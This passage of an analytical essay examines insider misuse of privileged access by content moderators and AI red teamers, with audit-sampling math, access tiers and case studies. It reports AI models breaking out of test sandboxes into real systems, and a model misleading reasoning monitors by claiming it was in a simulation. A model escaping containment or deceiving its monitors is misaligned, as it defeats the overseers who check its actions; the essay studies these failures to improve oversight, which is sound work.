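Former staff from El Paso and from Boise, Idaho, gave similar accounts of the spreadsheet, so their accounts are hard to dismiss. The audit is weak evidence against them because the company was investigating itself. But no independent inspection of the file has been made public, and Forbes did not report that anyone had taken copies.

If the accounts are right, the file broke nearly every rule of least privilege. American law requires a company that keeps CSAM after reporting it to minimise the number of employees with access, store it securely and destroy it if the police ask. At the time, the law protected companies for keeping it for 90 days (Congress extended this to a year in 2024), but Turner believed the file dated from the start of the contract, which had begun by the end of 2019. Another moderator, AnaSofia Lerma, said that during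 training she saw a sexual video of a child, and that she never came across such material in the job itself.

A training file is a particularly bad place for abuse images, because recruits see it before the employer knows how they behave at work. David Vladeck, a former head of consumer protection at the FTC, told Forbes that companies could easily make teaching tools without using real examples.

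In November 2022 Teleperformance promised to stop reviewing the most extreme material. Four months later its staff in Tunisia were still reviewing it for TikTok, and its finance chief said the company was honouring existing contracts, which typically lasted two to three years. Even if Teleperformance stopped completely, the images would probably just go to another firm, whose controls might be better or worse.

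### Second approvals and end dates

An employer can require a second person's approval for rare and powerful actions, such as exporting a file or opening an account outside an assigned case. If 1 in 1,000 staff would misuse the access and the software picks the approver at random, the chance that both people would misuse it is about 1 in a million.

That calculation holds only if the two decisions are independent. If team leaders joined the bribery scheme at Coinbase's contractor, as the plaintiffs allege, someone misusing access there could have found a willing approver. Approvers can also be honest but careless, like the Ring supervisor who thought it normal for an engineer to view so many accounts.

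Second approval is also slow, and requiring it for every report would nearly double the work. With CSAM, another person would also have to see the image.

Giving access an end date is a cheaper safeguard. An evaluator who needs a model for two weeks but keeps the login for a year could run short of money or quarrel with the company in that time. The Ring order's yearly check would catch forgotten permissions like this one, but possibly not for months. If the limits are very short, though, staff who are tired of renewing will ask for more access than they need, and busy managers will approve the requests without reading them.

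### Different levels of access to an AI model

A red teamer can do much more damage with a copy of a model than with a login, so a developer can grant each level of access separately. Fine-tuning, the third level in the table, means training the model further on a chosen set of examples.

| Level | What a misuser could gain | Suitable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Using the model with filters on | Any bypass they discover | Named account with an end date |
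| Using it with filters off | Dangerous answers | Only the filters relevant to the test switched off |
| Fine-tuning it | A version that no longer refuses, while the developer hosts it | Developer runs the training; a second person approves |
| Holding the weights | A permanent copy without filters or logging | Very few people, on central servers |

Most red teaming needs only the first two. Evaluators sometimes need to fine-tune a model, for example to find out how easily a thief could remove its safeguards. They can do this without holding the weights by sending their examples to the developer, which trains the model and lets them query the trained model, but they have to trust the developer to run the training as they asked.

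What a tester learns is harder to control. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can keep a model's weights on secured servers, but the techniques for building models are spread across code, documents and people's heads. These techniques can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A working way round a model's safeguards is similarly hard to contain, since it may be short enough to remember.

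Their main answer is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information so that few people know all of it. They set out five levels of security and think the third, which includes an insider-threat programme, is probably achievable in a company that still runs much like an ordinary one. The top two may require isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Compartmentalisation has a drawback for red teaming, because testers who can't see each other's findings will waste time rediscovering the same flaws and may miss attacks that combine two of them.

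A developer has more control when testers work on its own systems, because it can apply the same settings to everyone and cut off an account immediately. When testers work on a vendor's systems, the developer depends on the vendor's security, as it did with the contractors who used Mythos Preview outside their assigned work. But a developer's own systems can also fail on a large scale. For example, Anthropic's human feedback platforms ran without biology filters for almost a year.

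Outside evaluators also object that a developer hosting the test could watch their methods and train the next model to pass. Google DeepMind addresses this by not logging outside evaluators' prompts. A third party trusted by both sides could hold the records instead, but then another organisation would have sensitive access.

### A flagged image and a red-team session

No company has published a process that combines all these controls, but they fit together fairly easily. Suppose a user reports an image in a private chat.

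1. Software checks the image's hash against a database of known CSAM. There is no match, but an AI classifier rates it as probable child abuse and sends it to the child safety queue.
2. The system assigns the case at random to one of the trained reviewers on duty. The others can't open it.
3. The reviewer works in a room without phones, on a computer that can't save or send files. The image appears blurred and in grey, with the surrounding messages but without the users' names.
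4. She uncovers enough of the image to be sure, and classifies it as CSAM. If she recognises the child or the sender, she passes the case to a supervisor.
5. The platform removes the image, closes the account and reports both to NCMEC. A second reviewer checks the decision afterwards, because waiting could leave a child in danger.
6. The image moves to a locked store that neither reviewer can open, and the platform deletes it when the legal retention period ends. The first reviewer's access ended when she made her decision, and a log records what she uncovered.

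A misuser in her place would have seen one image that he didn't choose, and would have no copy of it.

The red-team session begins with a written task to find out whether an unreleased model can write working attacks on a certain type of software. The tester asks to have the cybersecurity filters turned off. A manager outside the testing team approves, and the developer creates an account that lasts five days and keeps the biology filters on.

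The tester logs into a computer that the developer hosts. Before the first question, someone checks that the test network has no internet connection. That check would have mattered in the evaluations where Claude models broke into real companies' systems.

On the third day the model writes a working attack. The tester saves it in a restricted folder on the developer's computer and describes the flaw in a report. A second person reads the report, removes the attack code, and sends the rest to the engineers who will fix the filters. The tester's account closes on the fifth day. He can't keep the model or the code, but he probably remembers roughly how the attack worked, so the developer still depends on his character to some extent.

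### The lawsuits over WhatsApp

Later allegations of broad staff access at WhatsApp, which Meta owns, are unproven. Attaullah Baig, a former security manager there, sued Meta in September 2025, alleging that it had fired him for raising security concerns. He claims that around 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to user data and could move or steal it without leaving an audit trail, according to CyberScoop's *Former WhatsApp security manager sues company for privacy violations, professional retaliation* (2025). Baig says he discovered this through an exercise with Meta's central security team after joining in 2021.

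Meta says it dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims are distorted. The US workplace safety agency rejected his retaliation complaint and doubted that the law covered what he had reported. In March 2026 a judge dismissed his lawsuit because he hadn't adequately alleged that he reported breaches of securities rules, but left him free to try again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). Meta has since asked the court to dismiss the fourth version of his complaint permanently, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*. Neither the agency nor the judge settled what the 1,500 engineers could open.

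In a January 2026 lawsuit, a group of WhatsApp users alleged that Meta employees could read private messages after sending engineers a "task" explaining why they needed access, often without any scrutiny. WhatsApp says this is false. It uses end-to-end encryption, under which only the sender and the recipient should hold the keys. A judge dismissed the case in July because the complaint didn't explain how its anonymous whistleblowers knew this, according to Courthouse News' *WhatsApp dodges lawsuit over message privacy*. She allowed the users to file again and refused to penalise them, since Meta's evidence didn't completely rule out the allegations. Bloomberg's *Meta, WhatsApp Sued by Texas Over Secure Message Protections* (2026) reports that Texas has brought a similar suit, which Meta also disputes.

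If the encryption works as Meta describes, it limits staff more strictly than any rule about assigned cases, because employees can't read a message unless someone in the chat reports it. But the company also can't find abuse that nobody reports.

Broad access can also result from poorly organized data. Peiter Zatko, formerly Twitter's top security executive, told the US Senate in 2022 that the company didn't know what data it had or where it was. As a result, he said, employees needed "too much access to too much data on too many systems". A company can't limit reviewers to the data for their assigned cases until it knows where that data is.

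### Fewer reviewers, worse material

AI moderation can keep staff from seeing harmful material. Elton reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, and that the company says automated systems removed over 97% of them. That leaves fewer than 6 million removed in other ways. In August 2025, TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London.

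TikTok's percentage covers everything from spam to child abuse, so it doesn't show how much of the worst material human moderators still see. If AI handles the easy cases and sends them the difficult ones, each remaining moderator could see more of that material than before.

Take the platform with 1,000 moderators, each reviewing 500 reports a week, 1% of which contain abuse images. Suppose AI takes over 95% of the other reports but only half of those with abuse images. (These figures are invented.)

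| Each week | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that people review | 500,000 | 27,250 |
| Moderators needed | 1,000 | about 55 |
| Abuse images that people see | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Abuse images per moderator | 5 | about 46 |

About 945 people no longer see any abuse images at work, but each remaining reviewer sees nine times as many. Their job is now more distressing for honest people and more attractive to someone who wants the images, so the selection ratio could rise.

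The number of images that would-be misusers see depends on their share of the staff multiplied by the number of images that people review. If they were 1 in 1,000 moderators both before and after automation, they would see 2.5 images a week instead of 5. If their share rose to 4 in 1,000, they would see 10, even though there would be fewer of them in total. In this example, automation reduces the number they see only if their share less than doubles.

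A platform that already had a specialist CSAM team would see much less of this effect, because those reviewers were already getting the worst material. Screening 55 people thoroughly and giving them a secure room also costs less than doing the same for 1,000. The risk is greatest when a company shrinks the team but spends nothing extra on protecting the remaining reviewers or the material they see.

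Automation also exposes the people who train the AI to harmful material. One of the former Teleperformance workers who described the training file to Forbes was assigned to teach TikTok's AI to recognise the app's worst videos. He said his trainers showed him uncensored images of child abuse within days of his starting the job.

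## Auditing what reviewers do

Even under strict limits, a reviewer who opens a flagged image or a red teamer who works with the filters off has some access that they could misuse. An audit checks afterwards how they used it. Audits can also affect who applies, because anyone who has heard about them will expect a higher chance of getting caught (*p* in the earlier model).

### What an audit needs

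An auditor needs a record of everything each reviewer opened, searched for or typed, and reviewers must not be able to edit it or turn off the logging. Outsourcing firms commonly re-check a sample of moderators' decisions, but this tests accuracy and mostly finds careless moderators. A moderator could decide all 500 of a week's reports correctly and still spend his breaks reading an ex-girlfriend's messages, which involves no decision to re-check.

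The employer should keep the raw record as well as the software alerts drawn from it. While Anthropic's biology filters were off on its human feedback platforms, the system sent no flagged messages for review. The Next Web reports that nobody could find the messages it missed later without the raw transcripts, which Anthropic still had.

A record of account access is hard to interpret without the reason for it. If a moderator opened a stranger's account, the auditor can't tell whether that was proper without knowing which report the moderator was handling. A case number assigned by the system is better than a reason the moderator typed, because software can check the number, while a typed reason such as "investigating abuse" would fit almost any account.

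The person who audits a reviewer's activity log should not report to that reviewer. At Ring, a supervisor at first thought it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts. Peter Williams, who stole hacking tools from Trenchant, also led the company's investigation into a leak.

Auditors who check the work of CSAM reviewers could see the same images, so the auditing job might attract the same would-be misusers. Auditors can do most of their work from the access log, which records who opened what, when and for which case. They need to open an image only when the log isn't enough, and a second person can then check when they did so.

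### How much a random sample catches

Few employers can afford to have people read everything. Suppose a misuser commits *k* improper acts, an auditor reads a random share *s* of everyone's acts, and the auditor recognises misuse with probability *d* when it comes up. The chance that the auditor both reads and recognises any one improper act is *sd*, so the chance of missing it is 1 − *sd*. The chance of missing all *k* is that number multiplied by itself *k* times. Therefore

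chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *sd*)^*k*

The table assumes that auditors recognise half of the misuse they read.

| Improper acts | Auditors read 2% | Auditors read 10% | Auditors read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 97% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Auditing a sample of activity works well against people who misuse their access often. The Ring employee watched thousands of recordings. If auditors had checked 1% of views and recognised a tenth of the misuse they saw, they would have had about an 86% chance of catching someone who watched 2,000. But a Facebook engineer who looked up one woman before one date would probably have escaped any audit that didn't check every lookup.

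Auditing even a small sample of views might deter some people who would take the job in order to misuse it. In the earlier example, such a person no longer finds the job worth taking once the monthly chance of getting caught passes 8%. If he plans 20 improper views a month and auditors recognise half of the improper views they read, they can reach that level by reading just under 1% of all views. He could lower his risk by looking less often, but he would then gain less from the access.

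The formula assumes that every improper act is equally easy to recognise, which is optimistic. Suppose half of misusers are careful and half are clumsy, and auditors always recognise the clumsy ones' improper acts but never the careful ones'. The average value of *d* is still 0.5, but reading everything now catches only half of the misusers instead of nearly all. An employer can roughly estimate *d* by planting mock violations in the sample and counting how many the auditors notice, though the employer may not think of the violations a careful person would commit.

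Larger samples also put more honest people under suspicion. The platform with 1,000 moderators handles 500,000 reports a week, so a 2% sample is 10,000 reports and a 10% sample is 50,000. If auditors wrongly suspect 1 in 1,000 properly handled reports, they will raise about 10 false alarms a week with the 2% sample and 50 with the 10% sample.

Random sampling can also measure how common misuse is, which other audit methods can't do reliably. If auditors recognise half of the improper views they review and find five in a random sample of 10,000, the true rate is roughly 10 per 10,000. An employer that sampled moderators and engineers in the same way could compare the two groups, provided it also counted how many people were responsible for the improper views.

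A full log could also help show why someone took the job. With a 2% sample and *d* at 0.5, auditors catch an average of one improper act in 100. A moderator who starts in his first week and makes five improper searches a week would typically be caught after about 20 weeks. A full log would show that he began almost immediately, whereas the date of his dismissal might suggest that he changed after joining. The early start is much better evidence that he wanted the access when he applied.

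### Comparisons, decoys and tip-offs

Auditors can also choose whom to examine by comparing people who do the same work. If Ring had compared engineers on the same product, it would probably have noticed the man who watched women's recordings, and his supervisor would have seen that so much viewing wasn't normal.

The weakness of ranking reviewers against each other is that someone always ranks highest. A rule that flags the top 1% of 1,000 moderators each week will flag ten people even if nobody is misusing anything. It would have flagged Ralph Spencer at AOL, who viewed far more abuse images than his colleagues because he was building the company's detection system. It can also miss common misuse. If much of a support team is selling customer records, as the plaintiffs allege happened at Coinbase's contractor in Indore, the sellers will look normal compared with their colleagues.

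Some systems instead compare each person's current behaviour with their own past behaviour. This helps find someone who changes after a divorce or a bribe. It is much less useful against someone who took the job to misuse its access and does so from the first week, because there is no honest period to compare with.

A decoy record is a fake account or file that no real case should ever lead to, so anyone who opens one should be asked why. Decoys produce few false alarms, although an honest person might reach one by mistyping a name. They work best against people who browse. If 10 of every 10,000 accounts are decoys and a snooper opens 200 accounts at random, he has about an 18% chance of hitting one, but someone who looks up only his ex-girlfriend will never hit one. A decoy for people seeking CSAM can't contain real abuse images, but it could be an empty file with a suggestive label in a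 place reviewers have no reason to search.

Tip-offs have exposed several of the clearest cases. A co-worker noticed what the Ring employee was doing, and an outside tip alerted Anthropic to the contractors using its models beyond their assigned work. A colleague may notice a single improper act that a random sample would almost certainly miss, for example by hearing someone joke about what he read in a celebrity's messages.

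But a tip-off is useful only if someone is willing to make it and someone else takes it seriously. An agent at Coinbase's contractor could hardly have gone to her team leader if, as the plaintiffs allege, team leaders were taking part. Delaney and colleagues want AI companies to tell regulators whether staff can confidentially report that an outsider is targeting them. Such reports might stop some bribery before anything leaks. Tip-offs can also be mistaken or malicious, so they justify opening the log but not dismissing someone.

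### An experiment with 150 employees

All these methods try to infer intent from behaviour, and few experiments have tested whether that is possible. The best one comes from MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government. Its *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) describes how 150 employees in 2021 searched a live company network for sensitive internal information, collected it and sent it outside, while trying not to get caught.

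There were three groups. The first was told to send the information out as part of an everyday job for a government customer. The second had a nearly identical scenario, but the information was going to a competitor. The third had the same malicious scenario as the second and consisted of people with deep expertise in attacking and defending computer systems. Because the first two groups had the same task, differences between them should mostly reflect what people thought they were doing.

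Sensors recorded each person's activity in the week of the task, the week before and the week after. They covered files, email, messages, web browsing, printing, logins and more, and produced over 10 terabytes of data. Participants also explained their decisions in interviews and questionnaires. Behavioural psychologists and computer scientists then compared the groups.

MITRE found many signals of concern in how people searched for and gathered information, and that particular combinations of signals were informative. The summary doesn't list the signals. It also doesn't give the share of honest participants each one would have flagged, which an employer would need to work out how many innocent people it would investigate.

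Several standard tools didn't help, including anomaly detection, which flags unusual behaviour, and data loss prevention software, which monitors for sensitive files leaving the company. A plausible reason is that the honest group was also searching for internal documents and sending them outside that week. This was unusual behaviour, so anomaly detection would have flagged both groups.

The signals were much the same for remote and office workers. This is encouraging for employers whose moderators or raters work from home, although laptop sensors can't detect someone photographing the screen.

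The participants were following instructions, which limits what the experiment can show about real thieves. Nobody in the malicious groups had a grudge or a debt, or faced prison if the plan went wrong. Real thieves might be more nervous, or might take months to do what the participants did in a week. The experiment also tested only document theft. A voyeur may never collect or send anything, and so would produce few of the signals that come from gathering files.

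Would-be misusers are also far rarer in a real workforce than in this experiment, so even good signals would mostly flag honest people, for the same reason that screening does. MITRE gave malicious intentions to people who already worked there, so the experiment can show how an intention to steal affects behaviour, but not whether people who take a job in order to steal behave differently from those who decide to steal after being hired.

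### Why red teaming is hard to audit

An auditor would notice if a spam moderator asked an AI model for help making a pathogen, but a red teamer may make the same request as a routine part of the job.

This makes *d* very small in the formula. If auditors recognise only 5% of a red teamer's insincere requests, they would have to read every request to have a 64% chance of catching someone who makes 20 insincere ones. If they recognise half of a moderator's misuses, they could have the same chance by reading a tenth of the moderator's activity.

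Auditors can do better by comparing the prompts with the written task. A tester assigned to cybersecurity has no obvious reason to ask about viruses that infect people. Auditors can also compare the log with the tester's report. If the log contains eleven successful ways round the safeguards and the report describes eight, the tester should explain the other three. The tester may have thought they were duplicates or failed to notice that they had worked, but may also have withheld them to sell. An AI model could do most of this matching.

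Another possible sign is a tester who keeps asking for practical details long after proving that the safeguard fails. This is weak evidence, because a thorough tester may want to know how much the model will reveal. It would be a good reason to ask the tester why they continued, but not to accuse them of anything.

None of these checks can catch a red teamer who does the assigned work honestly, remembers a dangerous answer and uses it a year later at home. They also require a record, which Google DeepMind doesn't keep for outside evaluators.

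Another option is to use fewer human red teamers. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its safeguards and compared it with the people who entered its biology bounties between April and September 2026. Both tried to get answers to the same eight questions past three generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months.

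If this works as well elsewhere, developers could give dangerous access to far fewer people. But anyone who can read the system's output gets a collection of working bypasses, which is more useful to a thief than what most individual testers would find. The remaining jobs could become more attractive to people who want to misuse them, as with moderation jobs when AI takes the easy cases.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

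Until recently, a large AI company could not realistically read everything. Anthropic has now come fairly close while searching for cases where Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which a model also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic noticed this set in August 2026 while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluation group, and found a fourth incident in it.

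It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including everything from its Frontier Red Team. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed all of those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

A person reading one transcript a minute, full time, would need about 4,000 years to read the whole collection and 77 years to read the flagged part. So AI has made it possible to audit everything instead of a sample, at least for people whose work consists of typing to a model.

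The search was for misbehaviour by models, and misuse by staff would be harder to find. The first scan worked because internet access leaves web addresses in a transcript. A red teamer who secretly plans to keep a dangerous answer leaves no such searchable trace, so an AI reviewer might have to read all 481 million transcripts closely and would often have too little information to judge them.

A false explanation can also mislead an AI reviewer. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the most serious incident. The model had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, and the monitors accepted this and concluded that nobody was being harmed. A dishonest employee could similarly mislead a reviewer by writing a plausible reason in the case notes. Auditors should therefore check stated reasons against something the employee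 didn't write, such as the assignment record.

Anthropic also monitors its models' everyday work inside the company, but its coverage varies widely, according to figures thezvi quotes from its August risk report. One monitor reads a quarter of the exchanges in which a common coding agent might do something consequential, while Anthropic samples only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. If it audited people at those rates and recognised half of the misuse it reviewed, someone who committed 20 improper acts would have a 93% chance of getting caught at the first rate and a 2% chance at the second.

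A second stage then filters the alerts, and people read about 50 transcripts a week. According to thezvi, this stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it discards most of the real problems. Misuse can be missed at each stage, so the overall detection rate, *d*, is the product of the rates at each stage. If the first stage catches 80% of misuse, the second keeps half of that, and the human reader recognises 80% of what is left, *d* is only 0.32.

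Anthropic aims to have AI search its development logs for concerning behaviour, including by staff, by 1 January 2027. It redacted parts of the public version of this plan to avoid helping attackers, but shares the full version with all its full-time employees. This lets any would-be misuser among them study the plan, but it also means that employees know about the monitoring, which can't deter them otherwise.

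The records help only if someone reads them in time. After the first three incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the test logs as they came in would have revealed the problem sooner, and that it and its evaluation partner could have reviewed transcripts more thoroughly.

### Who checks, and who finds out

Wikimedia has one of the more open arrangements for auditing volunteers. Trusted editors called CheckUsers can see the internet addresses behind accounts, which helps them find people who run several accounts. The system logs each lookup, and other CheckUsers on the same wiki can read the log. A wiki must have at least two CheckUsers or none, so they can check on each other.

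The Ombuds Commission handles complaints about misuse of the CheckUser tool and breaches of the privacy policy. The Wikimedia Foundation appoints its members, who are volunteers from different Wikimedia projects, and the commission publishes summaries of its work. Its members can review a case from outside the local community, which matters on a wiki where the CheckUsers are all friends. But the commission depends largely on complaints, and people don't normally learn that someone has looked up their IP address, so misuse that no other CheckUser notices may never reach it.

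Online companies publish much less. The dismissal figures for Google and Facebook came from a leak and a book. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many people work on moderation, which is otherwise hard to find out, but not how many of those people misused their access.

The newest duties apply to AI developers, and Delaney and colleagues compare three sets of them.

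| Rules | What a developer must do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which have nearly the same text | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using its own models internally, and report on internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule | No minimum standard for the plan |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Protect against insider threats and describe all its security measures to the EU's AI Office | Binds only companies that sign it |

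SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or be badly hurt. The EU code's deadlines for serious incidents range from two to 15 days.

The state laws are about catastrophes, so they would presumably cover an employee who used an unfiltered model to prepare a biological attack, but not one who read users' private chats. The EU code explicitly mentions insiders, though it includes AI models that sabotage or leak their own weights. As Delaney and colleagues describe them, none of these duties requires a company to count the staff it has caught misusing access.

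Their proposal would fill part of this gap by having companies confidentially tell regulators how many people have sensitive access and how many the company has flagged. Companies would break down the access counts by whether people can query a model, train it further or reach its weights, and would include retired models that are still powerful. They would also report every staff breach of security rules, whether or not they established bad intent, and explain anything they leave out.

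A regulator could use these numbers to calculate rates, but the rates could be misleading. Suppose one company flags six of the 300 people who can use its unfiltered models, and another flags six of 6,000. The first company's rate is 20 times the second's. The first company may attract more people who want to misuse its models, or it may just read far more of its logs. To tell the difference, the regulator would also need each company's *s* (how much its auditors read) and *d* (how often they notice planted violations).

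Companies can reasonably keep the details of their defences confidential, but confidentiality would also keep the figures from researchers studying whether these jobs attract people who want to misuse them. A regulator could publish combined totals for all companies after a year's delay without helping an insider at any one company much.

### The OpenAI dismissals and wrongful accusation

If a log shows that an employee sent internal documents to an outside organisation, the employee might be a spy, a whistleblower or someone whose job is to deal with that organisation. A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows how hard such cases can be for outsiders to judge.

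OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and had found a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026).

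The researchers give a different account. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it brought in METR to investigate. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he said he was told he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, and he said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

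OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the researchers had broken clear policies. It has not published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true if the researchers broke a written rule that their team had routinely ignored.

This dispute is about how employees handled information. Neither side has suggested that any of the three joined OpenAI to misuse their access, and all three had worked on AI safety for years beforehand. Counting them as three cases of misuse by oversight staff would make safety work look more attractive to wrongdoers than the evidence supports. The Google figures may have the same problem, since they could include the employees the company fired during its conflict with activist staff.

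Korbak, Wang and Balesni also argue that their dismissal will make other people afraid to speak. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone has to guess where the line is. If they are right, that fear would also weaken audits, because frightened employees send fewer tip-offs.

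Clear permission in advance would prevent some of these disputes. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR to investigate its own four incidents, and the agreement lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR. An auditor who found an employee sending METR a sensitive document could check whether the agreement allowed it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it.

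When no such permission exists, an employer can still reduce the risk of accusing the wrong person. A second auditor can review the record without knowing the first auditor's conclusion. The employee can see the evidence and explain it before the employer decides anything. The employer can also treat "broke a rule" and "meant harm" as separate findings, since a log is usually much better evidence of a violation than of intent.

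Wrongful accusations also affect who applies. In the earlier model, let *q* be the monthly chance that an employer wrongly accuses an honest person, who then suffers the same penalty *F* as a real misuser. The job is now worth more to the would-be misuser than to the honest person by

(*d* − *m*) + *v* − (*p* − *q*)*F*

Here *d* is again the honest person's distress, and *p* is the total chance that the employer accuses the misuser. Auditing therefore improves the mix of applicants only to the extent that it leads the employer to accuse misusers more often than honest people.

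With blurred images, the job in the earlier example was worth $1,850 a month to an honest person whose next best job was worth $1,800. A 2% monthly chance of a wrongful $5,000 penalty would reduce its value to $1,750, so they would no longer apply. If an employer audits more aggressively and *q* rises by as much as *p*, the job becomes less attractive to everyone, but would-be misusers lose no more than honest people do.
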